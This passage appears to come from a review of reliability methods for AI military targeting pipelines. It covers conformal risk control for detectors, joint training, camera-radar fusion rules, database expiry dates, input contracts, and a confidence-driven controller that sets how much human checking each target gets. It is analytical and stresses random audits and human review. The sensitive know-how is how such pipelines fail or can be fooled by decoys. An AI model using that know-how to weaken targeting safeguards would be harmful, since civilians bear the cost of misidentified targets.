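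*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sets a detector's confidence threshold, then how much to enlarge each box and how many labels to keep. It uses risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error, such as the share of objects missed. The rule counts one extra failure to allow for the next, unseen case. To keep the average miss rate at or below 5% with 99 labelled launchers, the detector may miss at most four of them at the chosen threshold, because (4 + 1) / 100 = 5%.

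In tests on everyday photographs, the error rates were at or very close to their targets, but the output was sometimes too vague to use. One version with a total error target of 10% kept about 26 boxes per image and an average of 8.7 labels per box. With a target of 20%, the average fell to 0.9 labels per box. Some other settings produced boxes as large as the whole image.

The method limits misses but not false alarms. This is a big gap for a targeting pipeline, because a detector could meet its guarantee by sending every truck it sees to the classifier.

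In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) choose the set of labels first and then make the margin around the box wide enough for any label in the set. On one street-scene dataset, the label sets averaged 1.8 labels with an error target of 1%. They didn't run this version on two harder datasets, where uncertain labels would have led to large sets and very loose boxes. They tested box margins on unfamiliar scenes after recalibrating with labelled images from those scenes, so the results don't show how the margins perform when conditions change and nobody notices.

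The most practical result for a detector and classifier comes from satellite images. In *TriCCOT*, Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues (2026) measured the detector's usual box errors and adjusted every box to allow for them. They trained the classifier on the adjusted crops so that it learned from the kind of input it would receive. Removing the adjustment lowered average precision from 76.5% to 69.1%. This comparison was only with no adjustment, so a fixed margin might have helped as much.

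A conformal method can also indicate which stage to repair. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) compares the final error with the error that remains when the second model receives the correct input, as in an oracle run. If a position is normally off by 30 metres but only by 10 with correct input, the first model accounts for 20 metres of the error. The method keeps a separate margin for each model's share of the error, so growth in the first model's share suggests that model needs retraining. The real-world tests used supply-chain and stock-market data. To use the method, a targeting program would have to keep finding out what the first model's correct outputs should have been.

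### Training the stages together

Training all the models together reduces the mismatches that separate training can create. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that engineers may tune object detection for scores that have little to do with planning a safe path. Similarly, a targeting detector might score well for drawing tight boxes around objects even though the classifier needs some of the surrounding image.

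Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, compares the two designs for self-driving cars. In a modular system, a misread traffic light can lead to a wrong path and a collision, but engineers can trace the fault to a module. An end-to-end system uses a single network to go straight from camera to steering, so it has no hand-overs between modules, but it's hard to find out why it made a bad decision. It also needs large and varied training data, which would be a problem for rare targets. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) adds that engineers can replace the parts of a modular system independently.

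Kapse favors hybrid designs but reports no head-to-head safety test, and notes that the field lacks standard benchmarks for comparing designs. The review's checklist for choosing a design fully or partly matched seven of ten published driving systems. This shows that the checklist reflects what designers already do, but it doesn't show that their choices were safer.

A targeting program could keep separate models with readable boxes and labels but train them together. The boxes might then no longer show exactly where objects are. For example, the detector might learn to draw every box slightly too far left because the classifier has adapted to that shift. An oracle run, which gives the classifier true boxes, could then make the classifier less accurate and point to the wrong fault. Joint training is also hard to arrange among many suppliers, so separate models trained on each other's real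 outputs are probably more realistic.

### A second sensor

How much a second sensor helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each flag 90% of launchers and 5% of other objects, with independent errors, in an area with 100 launchers and 9,900 other objects:

| Rule | Launchers passed on | Other objects passed on | Cases for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
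| Both must flag the object | 81 | 25 | 0 |
| Either can flag it | 99 | 965 | 0 |
| Both flag it, or a person decides | 81, plus any the person approves | 25, plus any the person approves | About 960 |

A decoy built to fool both sensors could pass even the strictest rule. A check against other data can also miss an error if both sources copied the same record. At Minab, the school's website would have been a better check than another map made from the target database.

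### Origins, expiry dates and input contracts

To prevent double counting, origin records should identify the original observation, including the sensor and the time. If a record is missing, the system can fall back on covariance intersection to combine position estimates, since this method doesn't require knowing how their errors are correlated. Even complete records can't show that two separate sensors saw the same decoy.

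Database entries could also carry the date of the last check and an expiry date that suits the object. A truck's recorded position might expire within minutes, while the record of a building's use might expire after a year. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff note in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that planning can take place one to four days before an operation, and many vehicles will have moved by the time it begins.

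Buildings change more slowly, but the errors accumulate. If 2% of listed buildings changed use each year and nobody updated the list, 18% of entries would be wrong after ten years. Checking 10,000 entries once a year would take about 27 checks a day. Requiring a yearly check would have given analysts a reason to look again at Minab, but it wouldn't have helped if someone had only renewed the date or checked the entry against another copy of the same record.

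An input contract is a written list of what a stage can accept, and software checks each input against it. For a vehicle classifier, the contract might require:

- an image less than two seconds old, with its time from a shared clock
- a vehicle at least 30 pixels long
- a camera and weather conditions that the test data covered
- a version of the detector that engineers have tested with this classifier

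The last item would flag an update that changed what a 0.5 score means. The account of Sightline's software describes something similar, a "confidence envelope" of conditions covered by the test data. It also describes size and motion checks between stages, which could reject a "truck" that is 40 metres long or moving at 300 kilometres an hour.

A contract covers only the problems its writers anticipated. A good decoy has the right size, speed and timestamp, so it can pass the checks. If the limits are too tight, the software will reject real launchers seen from an unusual angle.

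The case for origin records, expiry dates and contracts is based mostly on known failures, not on experiments that measured how many errors these measures prevent. The measures are still worth having because they also give investigators a record of which evidence each stage used.

### Should confidence decide when a person checks?

Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose using the models' confidence to decide how much human checking each target gets. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, more than analysts could inspect at every step.

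One design uses a controller that decides how much people check, based on the model's confidence and a risk tolerance set by the commander. When both are low, people verify every stage. When both are high, software handles everything up to the final approval, which is always left to a person. In intermediate cases, a person steps in if either the classification confidence or the assessed risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict test.

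The controller uses fuzzy logic to avoid abrupt cutoffs. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.25. Each rule assigns minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) oversight. Results of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for instance, would average 0.5, or moderate oversight.

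The proposal directs analysts' time to where the model is unsure, which is sensible if the model's confidence is reliable. But Lowrance and colleagues treat the classifier's score as a probability, and the experiments with cloud show how badly that can fail. They warn that a model trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes on partly hidden ones in winter. If the model stays confident in winter, the controller will reduce human checking when more is needed.

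Suppose the pipeline produces 1,000 detections, 700 of them with high confidence, and the commander has set a high tolerance for risk. The other 300 go to analysts:

| | Familiar conditions | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence detections that are right | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong detections that skip the earlier checks | 35 | 280 |
| Wrong detections left if the final officer rejects 69% | 11 | 87 |

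The 69% is the rough and probably optimistic estimate from the West Point cadets. The analysts' queue has 300 cases in both columns, so the commander could not tell from their workload that the model had got worse.

Sending a random 5% of the high-confidence detections to analysts would provide that warning. They would check 35 extra cases and find about two errors in familiar conditions but about 14 under the new camouflage. The commander could then require analysts to check every detection until engineers had fixed the problem. The controller could also send analysts more detections whenever the weather, sensor or location falls outside the test data, whatever the model's confidence.

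Confidence can also be too low. If 900 of the 1,000 detections go to analysts at five minutes each, the queue holds 75 hours of work instead of 25. A commander under pressure might then raise the risk setting to clear the queue.

Missed targets never reach the controller. Lowrance and colleagues say that only spot checks of the sensor data, made without cues from the AI, can find these targets. They present the controller as a concept and leave experiments to future work.

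### Misses, delay and workload

Every check that can reject an object can also lower recall. If five checks each wrongly blocked 2% of launchers, and their errors were independent, a pipeline's recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

Having people review blocked objects can recover some of those launchers, but it takes time. At one minute each, the 960 disagreements between the camera and the radar would take 16 hours of work. If a case waits half an hour for review, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by then.

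Passing on all the label scores, the origin of each report and the model versions doesn't block anything, so it needn't lower recall. It takes some storage and engineering work, and suppliers have to agree on a format. A program with a limited budget should probably start with this, then add random checks of confident detections before it lets software skip any human checks.
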